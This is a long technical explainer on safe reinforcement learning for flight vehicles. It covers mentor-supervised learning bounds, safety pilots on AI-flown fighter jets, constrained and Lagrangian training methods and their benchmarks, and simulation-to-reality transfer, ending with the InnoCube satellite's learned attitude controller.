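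This works only if advice carries over between similar situations. Write $\mu(x,a)$ for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m(x)$ for the mentor's choice there. The assumption, which they call local generalisation, is that for some constant $L$

$$\left|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Using advice from situation $x'$ in situation $x$ lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. If $L$ is 0.01 and the situations are 2 units apart, the chance falls by at most two percentage points.

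Local generalisation alone does not guarantee safety. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the rate at which a learner asks its mentor for help falls to zero, then for a long enough run there is a world where the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe. The proof divides the situations into many small sections, and the learner cannot infer the safe action in one section from the safe action in another. A learner that seldom asks has no advice for most sections and must guess. Each wrong guess carries a small risk of catastrophe, and over many sections these risks add up to near certainty.

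The paper rules out such worlds by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples when mistakes are harmless. If the class is simple in the sense of having finite "VC dimension", the situations must also be fairly spread out, so that nobody can keep steering the learner into the hardest cases. The situations can come in any order if the class has finite "Littlestone dimension", which is a stricter requirement.

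Under these assumptions, suppose that $n$ numbers describe each situation and the run lasts $T$ steps. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds are

$$\text{gap in survival chance}\lesssim T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T,\qquad \text{questions}\lesssim T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}.$$

The gap is the mentor's chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe, minus the learner's. As runs get longer, the gap shrinks toward zero and the learner asks the mentor about a smaller share of its steps. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a learner that matches a reckless pilot will crash about as often as the pilot does. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to abandon an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

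The bounds are also weak for vehicles with many sensors. If one number describes each situation, the learner would ask a question at about one step in ten over a million steps. InnoCube's network receives 39 numbers. If each counts as a separate dimension, the same formula allows questions at 88 per cent of a billion steps, and the limit on the gap in survival chance is above 1, so it rules out nothing. These are worst-case figures, and a real learner could do much better, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

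In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended the result from survival to reward. They compare the total reward of a learner and a mentor who start in the same place and then act separately, so a learner that falls into a trap loses reward for every step it stays there. The learner's average shortfall per step still approaches zero, even though it is never reset and some errors are permanent. They describe the algorithm as "not ready for practical usage". It needs a complete view of the vehicle's state and a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which no one yet knows how to build. Starting from recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions the learner asks the mentor.

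### Piloted test aircraft

The most prominent flights of AI agents under a safety pilot have been in fighter aircraft. The longest public record belongs to the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It carried learned agents in Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents learned to dogfight through "billions" of simulations and began flying the aircraft in late 2022. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers updated the aircraft's software overnight for the next morning's flight.

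According to The Debrief, two pilots stayed in the cockpit to monitor the aircraft and switch between agents to compare them, and they could take control at any moment. In September 2023 the X-62A flew its first dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, told reporters that they had not needed to take control in the 21 earlier test flights either. He would not say who won the dogfights, because the results are classified. Neither Kohler nor The Debrief says how close the pilots came to intervening, or what would have made them do so.

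Like the eight manoeuvres on the space station, 21 flights without a takeover provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if every flight had a 13 per cent chance of a takeover, 21 flights in a row would pass without one about one time in 20. The team also kept changing the software, so the flights did not all test the same policy.

Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reported that by May 2024 the Air Force was confident enough to put its own Secretary, Frank Kendall, in the front seat while the AI flew at more than 550 miles per hour. In April 2026 the X-62A went on to complete 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. The agent used a live infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated targets. A parallel programme tested rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators.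 Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, does not say how the agent had learned or whether a pilot ever took over.

The X-62A is a one-off research aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, under a programme called VENOM. The kit connects to the flight controls without changes to the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the flight came two years after work on the conversions began. DARPA does not say in its announcement how the agent was trained or whether the pilot had to take back control.

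The Swedish manufacturer Saab has also flown its own agents on the Gripen E fighter. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, published in November 2026, reports that an agent controlled the aircraft in simulated combat against opponents too far away to see. The agents had flown millions of hours in simulation and learned through "continuous evaluation of their actions against defined objectives". This sounds like reinforcement learning, though Saab says only that it uses various AI techniques. The report says that Saab built in safety and control from the start, but it does not say who could take over during the trials or whether anyone did.

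In the cases where developers have described the training, the policies learned by trial and error in a simulator. Safety pilots protected the aircraft during flight tests of policies that had already learned to fly. Their record is therefore evidence about supervised testing and does not show that a pilot could keep a fighter safe while an untrained policy explored.

### Where human takeover runs out

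People are slow compared with control software. The overseers in Pong took 0.8 seconds on average to judge one frame, and Saunders and colleagues doubt that anyone could get below 0.1 seconds. They conclude that their method does not suit inherently fast tasks. A controller that issues 50 commands a second would send 40 in 0.8 seconds. A safety pilot therefore cannot approve individual commands, and has to watch the aircraft's path and react when it looks wrong.

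A safety pilot needs enough height and distance to recover when a problem becomes visible. Kohler reports that the dogfighting aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed and they had been heading straight for each other, the pilots would have had 1.1 seconds. Test teams can give pilots more time by starting with gentler manoeuvres, and the X-62A team flew defensively before it let the agent attack. The F-16 also has an automatic system that steers away from an imminent collision if the pilot does not. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it has saved the lives of several trained pilots, who were flying the aircraft themselves.

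Overseers find it harder to stay attentive as the learner improves. If the learner attempted one catastrophe per 100,000 observations, the overseer in Pong would wait about 22 hours between vetoes. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who watch for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. Motivated people made the labeling mistakes in Road Runner. They had designed the experiment and were watching a slowed-down game for only a few hours. A good safety record can make the problem worse, since the supervisor then has less reason to expect trouble.

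Supervision is also expensive. Zhou and colleagues say manual takeover has such limited use because of the resources needed to monitor a whole training run. Watching one learner around the clock for a year takes 8,760 hours, or about five full-time jobs. At 0.8 seconds per decision, a person would need 25 years without a break to check the billion steps in InnoCube's last training round. The announcements of the fighter flights give no cost per hour, but every hour of training in the air would require fuel, maintenance and pilots' time. Few teams could pay for more than a tiny fraction of the experience a simulator provides.

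Supervisors of uncrewed vehicles depend on a radio link. InnoCube's operators could communicate with the satellite for at most 12 minutes at a time. For more distant spacecraft, the signal delay alone rules out a timely veto. A signal takes about 5 seconds to arrive from the Webb telescope, so even an operator who reacted instantly would be 10 seconds late. For Mars, the one-way delay is between about 3 and 22 minutes. A distant learner can still request permission if it can wait safely for the answer, as a parked rover can, but this won't work for an aircraft or a lander on its final descent.

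The fighter programmes are heading towards aircraft without pilots. DARPA plans to use the VENOM jets to prepare for human pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft, and Saab says its agents could fly an uncrewed aircraft. The safety pilot with the switch will then no longer be in the cockpit, so an automatic backup controller will have to do much of their job.

### What a learner gains from supervision

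With a mentor, the learner does not have to risk trying unknown actions, and in theory the mentor can be useful without being excellent. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their learner will come close to the mentor's own performance. But by their summary, Kosoy proved earlier that a learner can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That proof assumes a limited number of states and possible worlds, which makes it hard to apply to flight.

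In the Atari experiments, the learners with a Blocker scored much better than those that received only penalties and seemed to improve faster, so safety did not reduce performance. A stricter supervisor could well hold a learner back, since people tend to veto manoeuvres they do not recognise, and some of these may be safe and better than the familiar ones.

In a simulator, a learner can crash as often as it needs to, and no one objects to strange tactics. The X-62A's agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation. However, Hefron said the simulations had no rules about overloading the aircraft's structure, so the team had to add rules on how "not to break the airplane" before the agents could fly a real one.

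## Putting safety limits into the training objective

Designers can write a rule such as "do not overload the airframe" into the training objective. They define a constraint cost, a number that records violations and is kept separate from the reward. It could be 1 for each second above a temperature limit, or 1 for a crash, and 0 otherwise. They then must decide how the learner should weigh this cost against the reward.

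### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation. The learner maximises the expected sum of $r_t-\lambda c_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is the constraint cost and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this. InnoCube's reward formula penalised fast rotation and abrupt commands in this way.

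The penalty for a crash has to be large enough to outweigh what the learner gains by taking risks. Suppose a risky manoeuvre gains 10 points per flight and causes a crash once in 1,000 flights. Over 1,000 flights it gains 10,000 points and incurs one penalty, so the penalty must exceed 10,000 points to make the manoeuvre a net loss. If the manoeuvre caused a crash once in 100,000 flights, the penalty would have to exceed a million. A team that does not know the crash rate cannot tell whether its penalty is large enough, and the rate changes during training.

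Large penalties for rare events are also hard to learn from. With a penalty of 20,000, the manoeuvre loses 10 points per flight on average, but 999 flights in 1,000 score +10 and the other scores −19,990. A learner that tries the manoeuvre 1,000 times has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no crash, in which case the manoeuvre looks beneficial. The scores vary so much that the learner needs about 16,000 flights before the standard error of its average falls to 5 points, half the loss it has to detect. About 16 of those flights end in a crash. The large negative score from each crash can also outweigh the other data in that update and make the policy less likely to choose harmless actions that happened to precede the crash.

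Frequent, mild violations give the learner more information, but the right penalty can still be hard to find. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot earned its reward but incurred massive costs, while with a penalty of 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

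### Setting a budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) replaces the penalty with a budget. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book. A CMDP adds a cost function and a limit $d$ to the ordinary decision process, and the task is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d.$$

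The first sum is the expected return $J(\pi)$, and the second is the expected constraint cost $J_c(\pi)$. A vehicle can have several costs with separate budgets, such as one for propellant and one for heat. The designers state how much overheating is acceptable, which they may already know from a component's specification, and no longer have to decide how many points a degree of overheating is worth.

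Kushwaha and colleagues point out that the best policy for a CMDP may have to choose at random. Suppose a pilotless aircraft can make a fast approach, which causes a crash on 2 per cent of flights, or a slow one that never does. If the limit is set at crashes on 1 per cent of flights, the best policy picks the fast approach at random half the time. This meets the limit exactly, but each fast approach still carries a 2 per cent risk of a crash.

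For a small system with known transition probabilities, linear programming can find the best policy exactly, because both sums are linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. An aircraft has far too many possible states for this, so engineers train a neural network and enforce the budget approximately.

### Letting the penalty adjust itself

The Lagrangian method turns the budget back into a penalty, but the training algorithm sets the penalty's size. It works with the combined objective

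$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_c(\pi)-d\right)$$

where $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. Training repeats three steps:

1. Hold $\lambda$ fixed and update the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
2. Run the policy and measure its average constraint cost.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the cost is over budget and lower it if the cost is under budget: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\right)$.

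The learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) used a rate of 0.035 and a budget of 25 in its Lagrangian runs. At those settings, an average cost of 45 raises the multiplier by 0.7, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.35. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier as the price of a violation. A high multiplier at the end of training means that the policy gives up a lot of reward to stay within the budget.

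The multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded its limit, so the correction comes late. The multiplier then tends to keep rising until the policy is too cautious, after which the multiplier falls and the violations return. In one experiment by Achiam and colleagues, a four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update. Its violations then grew faster than the multiplier could adjust. In simpler tasks, the researchers also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000, which kept the policy within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward.

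Several later methods try to shorten the delay. One borrows the PID controller, a standard device in engineering, so that the multiplier responds to the size of the current violation and its trend as well as to the accumulated total. Belouadah and colleagues instead add a temporary extra penalty whenever the policy is over budget:

$$\lambda_{\text{effective}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,J_c-d)}{\lVert\nabla J_c\rVert^2}$$

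Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the update is meant to remove. The denominator measures how steeply the cost changes with the network's weights. Where the cost is steep, a small change in the weights can lower it a lot, so the extra penalty is weaker and less likely to overshoot. The extra penalty is zero once the policy is within budget, so it does not change which policies count as solutions.

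### Constrained policy optimization

The Lagrangian method aims for a final policy that meets the budget. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training within the budget too, or close to it. CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch at each update.

CPO first uses data from the current policy to estimate how a small change in the network's weights would alter the expected reward and cost. It then searches for the change that adds the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within the budget. The new policy must also stay inside a "trust region", which limits how far its action probabilities can move from the old ones, because the old data are a poor guide to a very different policy. If no policy in the region appears to meet the budget, CPO uses that update only to reduce cost.

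Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact update of this kind satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the trust region. The quantity $\epsilon$ looks at the state where the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost most, and measures the size of that change.

The second term can be very large. Belouadah and colleagues ran CPO with $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, which makes the term $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If each step has a cost of at most 1, the discounted cost of a run cannot exceed 100. With a budget of 25, the bound therefore rules out nothing unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.05.

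The bound also covers only the average cost over many runs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO as bounding the "worst-case constraint violation" at each update, but this means the largest possible excess in the average cost, and the cost of a single flight can be far higher. The proof assumes an exact update, while the working algorithm relies on estimates from limited data. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) observes that the resulting errors force CPO to take extra recovery steps, which do not always work well. As Zhou, Xie and colleagues point out in *GenSafe* (2024), estimates are poorest at the start of training, when the learner has the least data.

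In its original tests, on simulated tasks with a rolling point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it near there, while a Lagrangian method often went too far above or below it. The tests also included a safety margin, which raised the cost according to the predicted chance that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state.

### Meeting the budget and still crashing

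A policy can meet its safety limit and still destroy vehicles. A limit of 0.01 crashes per flight allows an average of ten crashes in 1,000 flights. Lu and colleagues make the same point about spacecraft, noting that individual runs may exceed a limit that the policy meets on average.

Discounting can make this much worse. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash at step 500 counts as only 0.0066 of a crash, so a policy that crashed at that step on every flight would meet a budget of 0.01. Designers can avoid this by leaving the cost undiscounted, which is straightforward for flights of limited length.

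A smaller budget helps if the learner can meet it. A budget of zero would allow no crashes, but the Lagrangian method then works badly. The multiplier rises with every violation and can never come down, since the average cost cannot fall below zero. The theory also weakens. Belouadah and colleagues, for example, assume that some policy stays below the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero.

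### Stricter limits and the data they need

Other constraints limit more than the average cost. Suppose an operator wants the cost of each flight to stay below 25 and compares two policies over 1,000 flights. The steady policy has a cost of 20 on every flight. The erratic policy has a cost of 0 on 990 flights, 500 on nine flights and 5,500 on one. Its average is only 10, but it exceeds the limit on ten flights.

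| Quantity | Constraint that limits it | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | CMDP budget | 20 | 10 |
| Share of flights above 25 | Chance constraint | 0% | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of flights | Conditional value at risk | 20 | 1,000 |
| Cost of the worst flight | Almost-sure constraint | 20 | 5,500 |

The erratic policy looks better on average cost and worse on everything else.

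A chance constraint limits the probability that something goes wrong at any point in a run. For a set of unsafe states, the condition is

$$\Pr\left(s_t\ \text{is unsafe for at least one } t\right)\le\xi.$$

A chance constraint differs from a CMDP budget when violations vary in size or happen repeatedly. It adds nothing if the only cost is 1 for a crash that ends the flight, because the expected number of crashes per flight then equals the probability of a crash. Checking a small probability also takes many flights. To be 95 per cent confident that the crash rate is below 1 in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 flights without a crash, and every update to the policy restarts the count. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) describes chance constraints as hard to solve directly. Most researchers approximate them or make further assumptions,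 such as known linear dynamics.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 1 per cent. It distinguishes a small overrun from a disaster, whereas a chance constraint counts each as one violation. But at 1 per cent, 10,000 flights yield only 100 useful samples, because the rest contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Averaging also dilutes events rarer than the chosen percentage. If one flight in 100,000 ends in a crash, it is only one of the 1,000 flights in the worst 1 per cent. *TRC* (2023) combines CVaR with a trust region like CPO's.

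Worst-case methods require a range of models instead of more flights. Designers specify, for example, every possible mass, wind and engine response, then search for the policy that performs best under the least favourable combination. Lu and colleagues say that researchers should justify the range they choose. The real vehicle may fall outside a range that is too narrow, but widening the range too far may leave no acceptable policy. The usual version still averages over chance events within each model, so the policy can still crash the vehicle through bad luck.

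Almost-sure constraints must hold with probability 1. One version limits the total cost of every run. A method called Sauté RL attempts this by including the remaining budget in the observation, so that the policy can become more careful as the budget runs down. A stricter version limits the cost at every step:

$$\Pr\left(c(s_t,a_t)\le\xi\right)=1\quad\text{for every } t.$$

No number of flights without a violation can prove that the probability of staying within a safety limit is exactly 1. The proof requires a model or an assumption, such as the smoothness of the ground around the simulated Mars rover. Kushwaha and colleagues note that engineers often enforce such limits outside the learner, for example with a filter on its commands.

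Wachi and colleagues' summary of the literature suggests how much these assumptions matter. Of the 17 works they list in which a learner explores under a limit on average cost, they credit only one with a theoretical guarantee of safety during training, and it is not CPO. Of the eight works that require the learner to stay within a fixed limit at every step with probability 1, they credit seven with such a guarantee.

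### What the benchmarks show

OpenAI released the first widely used benchmark for these methods, Safety Gym, in November 2019. According to the technology site Packt Hub, it had 18 simulated environments for safe exploration and nine more for debugging. Robots earn reward for tasks such as reaching a goal and incur costs for touching hazards. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) described the ambition as a self-driving car that could "learn to avoid accidents without actually having to experience them". *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, motivated the work with robots that must never injure people while exploring, but it proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework. The field has since largely measured average cost against a budget.

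Belouadah and colleagues tested 12 methods on nine tasks from the successor benchmark, Safety Gymnasium. Each method trained for 10 million steps on each task, five times with different random seeds, with a cost budget of 25 per run. Their own method finished within budget on all nine tasks. The standard Lagrangian method finished over budget on four, though usually by less than 2. CPO exceeded the budget by more on a task in which a simulated car had to press buttons while avoiding hazards, finishing with a cost of 33.3.

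They also measured how long their method took to get back within budget after a violation during training. For three walking and running robots, the averages ranged from 2.3 to 7.5 epochs of 20,000 steps each. Even the shortest average would mean about 47,000 steps with a policy that was over budget. Their count of violations leaves out the first 30 per cent of training, when a learner has the least data about what is dangerous.

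*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026) made a larger comparison, testing seven safe methods and one ordinary algorithm, PPO, on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each training run lasted 500 million steps and was repeated with ten seeds. A final policy counted as safe if its average cost over 128 test runs was below 25.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Tasks within budget, easy / medium / hard (of 8) | Best reward within budget (of 24) |
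|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 / 1 / 0 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 7 / 3 / 2 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrange multiplier | 7 / 8 / 8 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with PID control | 8 / 4 / 7 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds remaining budget to the observation | 3 / 2 / 1 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 5 / 6 / 6 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limits each update, as CPO does | 6 / 7 / 7 | 6 |
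| CRPO | Reduces cost when over budget, otherwise raises reward | 6 / 5 / 3 | 3 |

The plain Lagrangian method was the most reliable, meeting the budget on 23 of 24 tasks, but it earned the best reward on only two. The fixed penalty worked on most of the easy tasks and failed on most of the hard ones. PPOSauté had the strictest goal of the seven safe methods but met the ordinary budget least often, so a stricter goal does not by itself produce a safer policy.

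Tomilin and colleagues also measured violations during training for four of the methods on the easy tasks. P3O, which had the most wins overall, had the largest violations on seven of the eight tasks. When a humanoid robot had to run below a speed limit, P3O exceeded the budget by an average of more than 25 over all of training, which is more than the budget itself. Both multiplier methods also went over budget during training on that task, but the final policies of all three methods met it. On every task where either multiplier method had violations, the PID version had smaller ones than the plain Lagrangian method.

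Tomilin and colleagues found that all four methods noticeably violated the constraint on two navigation tasks. Seven years after Safety Gym, agents trained with these methods still need to have accidents before they can learn to avoid them.

Small differences between methods deserve little weight. On the easy CRAX tasks, the margin of error was about 40 per cent of the average score with three seeds and 22 per cent with five. The methods also did much worse with camera images than with direct measurements, which matters for any aircraft that navigates by camera. With images, the constrained methods lost reward on three tasks without reliably staying within budget, and no method learned anything useful on the other five.

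The benchmarks are poor measures of survival. A run that touches hazards 24 times counts as within the limit, a standard that would be unsuitable for an aeroplane. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety Gymnasium measures costs that add up over a run, while a survival constraint has to hold at each step.

### Fuel, heat and wear

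Budgets suit costs that build up gradually and do little harm in small amounts, such as propellant use, heating and wear on a reaction wheel. Sensors can measure these at every step, so the learner gets plenty of data without breaking anything, and a slight overrun usually shortens a component's life instead of ending the mission. Lu and colleagues found spacecraft studies that used CMDPs for debris avoidance, attitude control and lunar rover route planning, and they suggest CMDPs for propellant, thermal, actuator and pointing budgets. They recommend reporting violations on individual runs as well as the average cost.

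Even a fuel budget has to be checked for each descent as well as on average. A lander that uses an average of 8 kilograms of propellant from a 10-kilogram tank may still run out on a bad descent. The average is useful for planning many missions, but each lander also needs a reserve and a policy that takes the remaining fuel into account.

Tighter safety limits also reduce performance. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the limit for the Lagrangian method from 25 to 15, the policies lost much more reward than they gained when the limit rose from 25 to 35. An operator may accept that loss to protect a vehicle, but a lower limit on the average does not rule out a crash.

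None of these training methods checks commands in flight. The multiplier and the budget shape the network's weights during training and are not used once the policy is frozen. A vehicle that must never crash therefore needs separate protection while it flies. These methods also learn from violations of the safety limits, which such a vehicle must not commit, so the training has to happen elsewhere, usually in a simulator.

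## Training away from the vehicle, in simulation or on recorded data

A simulated crash wastes only a moment of computing time. Simulations also run much faster than real time. In its first stage of training, the wheel controller for the InnoCube satellite took 500 million one-second steps, which would have lasted about 16 years in orbit. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) notes that a carefully optimised set-up can train a quadrotor's controller within seconds.

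However, the policy has only learned to control the simulator. If the real vehicle behaves differently, the policy may fail in flight, where failures are expensive. Most research on spacecraft stops before flight. Of the 203 papers that Lu and colleagues reviewed, 189 offered little or no evidence beyond simulation, and 131 of those fell into a catch-all category of mostly simple or unspecified simulators. Only three papers reported running a learned policy in orbit, and two of those describe the same experiment.

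### The simulation-to-reality gap

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between simulated and real behaviour that can make a trained policy fail on the vehicle. Ballentine, Bapat and Cowlagi (2026), in *Mitigating Data Scarcity in Spaceflight Applications for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a vehicle's motion with an equation of the form

$$\dot{x}=f(x,u,w;\theta)$$

where $x$ is the vehicle's state, $\dot{x}$ is how fast the state is changing, $u$ is the command, $w$ stands for random disturbances such as wind, and $\theta$ for fixed properties such as mass. A simulator may have the wrong mass or leave out the wind. The function $f$ may also be wrong, for example because nobody included the delay before a wheel responds. Sensor errors widen the gap, since the policy acts on measurements of $x$ and never receives $x$ itself.

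Small errors grow with time. Suppose a lander's engine is slightly weaker than the simulated one, so the lander slows by 0.05 metres per second less each second. If it follows a fixed list of commands, after 40 seconds it is 2 metres per second too fast and 40 metres too low. A policy that receives new measurements at every step can correct much of the error as it develops.

Such corrections can be enough even for difficult flying. *ASTER* (2026) trained a policy in simulation to fly a 315-gram quadrotor with a 35-gram weight hanging from a cable, then ran it on the real drone with no further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. The drone flew a vertical loop, upside down at the top, without the weight falling into its rotors, and then a double loop. A motion-capture system tracked the drone in a space 5.5 metres square, so the policy faced much less sensing error than it would outdoors.

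### Measuring the vehicle

System identification narrows the gap by estimating the vehicle's properties, $\theta$, from experiments. InnoCube turned out to be unexpectedly magnetic after launch, so the Earth's magnetic field kept twisting it. Djebko and colleagues used its telemetry to estimate the strength of this magnetism, $\mu$, together with the constant error $b$ in its gyroscopes. They searched for the values that solve

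$$\min_{\mu,\,b}\ \sum\left\lVert I\dot{\omega}+\omega\times(I\omega)-\mu\times B\right\rVert^2.$$

Here $I$ is the satellite's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to turn, $\omega$ is its rotation rate after correction for $b$, and $B$ is the measured magnetic field. The first two terms give the torque that would explain the observed rotation, and $\mu\times B$ is the torque that the magnetism would produce. The best values make these two torques match as closely as possible across all the telemetry.

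The estimate was 0.459 ampere square metres along one axis. The satellite's magnetic coils can cancel such a field, but one set can produce only about 0.35. To check the method, the team switched on the coils in turn and applied the same calculation to the new telemetry. This gave coil strengths of 0.31 to 0.39, in line with what the team expected.

System identification can only estimate quantities that appear in the equations. It also needs flight data, which may not exist before the first flight. Ballentine and colleagues point out that experiments on complex vehicles are slow and expensive, and that too little data can produce poor estimates. The data also come mostly from manoeuvres the team considered safe, so the model is likely to be least accurate near the vehicle's limits.

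### Training across a range of simulators

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's physical parameters during training so that the policy works across a range of them. Instead of maximising the expected return for one set of properties, the learner maximises the average over many:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta)}\left[J_\theta(\pi)\right]$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the distribution from which the simulator draws the properties, and $J_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on a vehicle with properties $\theta$.

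For InnoCube, the team varied the moment of inertia by up to 15 per cent about each axis. This margin was generous, because their final estimate differed from the one based on the design drawings by at most 2.5 per cent. They also varied the orbit, including its height (by up to 5 kilometres).

The simulated sensor errors were based on measurements. The team put a ground model of the satellite in a vacuum chamber, cooled it, and switched off the pumps and coolers, which would have disturbed the sensors. They recorded the readings as the model warmed up and cut the recordings into 60-second pieces, each representing one manoeuvre. The team took the average of each piece as the sensor's constant error and the scatter around it as the noise. In training, each simulated manoeuvre had a new constant error and each second had new noise, both drawn from distributions 20 per cent wider than the measured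 ones.

One wide training range happened to cover an error that nobody had planned for. The team had intended to use two sets of coils to cancel the satellite's magnetism, but called off the necessary software update for safety reasons. One set left 0.11 of the 0.459 uncancelled, or about 24 per cent. This was just within the 25 per cent error that the final round of training had allowed for, whereas an earlier round had allowed for only 10 per cent.

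Lu and colleagues describe a study in which a policy trained with varied inertia did slightly better than a conventional controller tuned for the same range, and about as well as controllers tuned for each case. In another study, on spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere, domain randomisation helped within the range of dynamics it sampled, but a hybrid controller did better outside that range.

A good average score across the range can hide failures on some of the simulated satellites, and the real one might resemble those. Domain randomisation also cannot supply a physical effect that is missing from the equations, so varying a wheel's mass will never simulate a wheel that does not respond to commands.

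### Curricula and fine-tuning

A curriculum arranges training tasks from easy to hard. InnoCube's designers originally wanted one controller for both the wheels and the magnetic coils, but a single wheel command can cancel the effect of hundreds of coil commands. Training with both from the start therefore makes it hard to identify which coil commands helped. The team instead trained the wheel network first, in runs of 50 simulated seconds with only the orbit and inertia varied. They then froze it while training the coil network, and finally alternated between the two in runs of 5,000 seconds. They added sensor noise and other disturbances later.

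Curricula help a learner find a good policy, but they add no information about the real vehicle and do not guarantee safety even in the simulator. Lu and colleagues cite a policy trained with a curriculum to turn a satellite without pointing it in a forbidden direction. The policy still broke this rule on some runs in randomised tests.

Fine-tuning means training an existing policy further under new conditions. Fine-tuning in an updated simulator endangers nothing, but fine-tuning on the vehicle brings back the risks of exploration. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* notes that most learned quadrotor controllers stay fixed once deployed, which limits how well they adapt to changing conditions.

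*A Survey of Offline and Online Learning-Based Algorithms for Multirotor UAVs* (2024) describes a quadrotor controller that learns both before and during flight. The policy trained before flight could control the quadrotor with up to 50 per cent more payload, while a conventional controller failed at 30 per cent. A copy of that policy keeps learning in flight to make up for the simplified model used in the earlier training. If the quadrotor comes close to its safety limits, the original policy takes over until the quadrotor is back in the safe range.

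Fine-tuning can also make a policy worse at things it already does well, as when the Pong player stopped avoiding the bottom of the screen. Lu and colleagues recommend checking each update for lost abilities and keeping a way to undo it.

### LeLaR in orbit

The controller for InnoCube is called LeLaR, from the German for "learning attitude control". According to the University of Würzburg, the project began in July 2024 with about €430,000 of public funding. An earlier project, HOPAS, aimed to test a learned controller on the European satellite OPS-SAT, but only its supporting software ran in orbit.

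LeLaR flew only its wheel network. The coil network was meant to slow the wheels down gradually, which takes more than 2,000 seconds, and the first tests had to fit into a single radio pass.

Shortly before the first test, the operators tightened the satellite's safety limits. The training simulator had allowed wheel speeds of up to 16,400 revolutions per minute (rpm). The operators limited two of the wheels to 1,000 rpm, the third to 500 rpm, and the satellite's rotation to 20 degrees per second about each axis. The flight software cut off any wheel command above its limit, which had never happened in training.

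The first manoeuvre took place on 30 October 2025. The network brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its target on all three axes after 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording. The University of Würzburg called the test a world first, which is true of satellite attitude control, although another team had flown a learned policy on a robot inside the International Space Station five months earlier.

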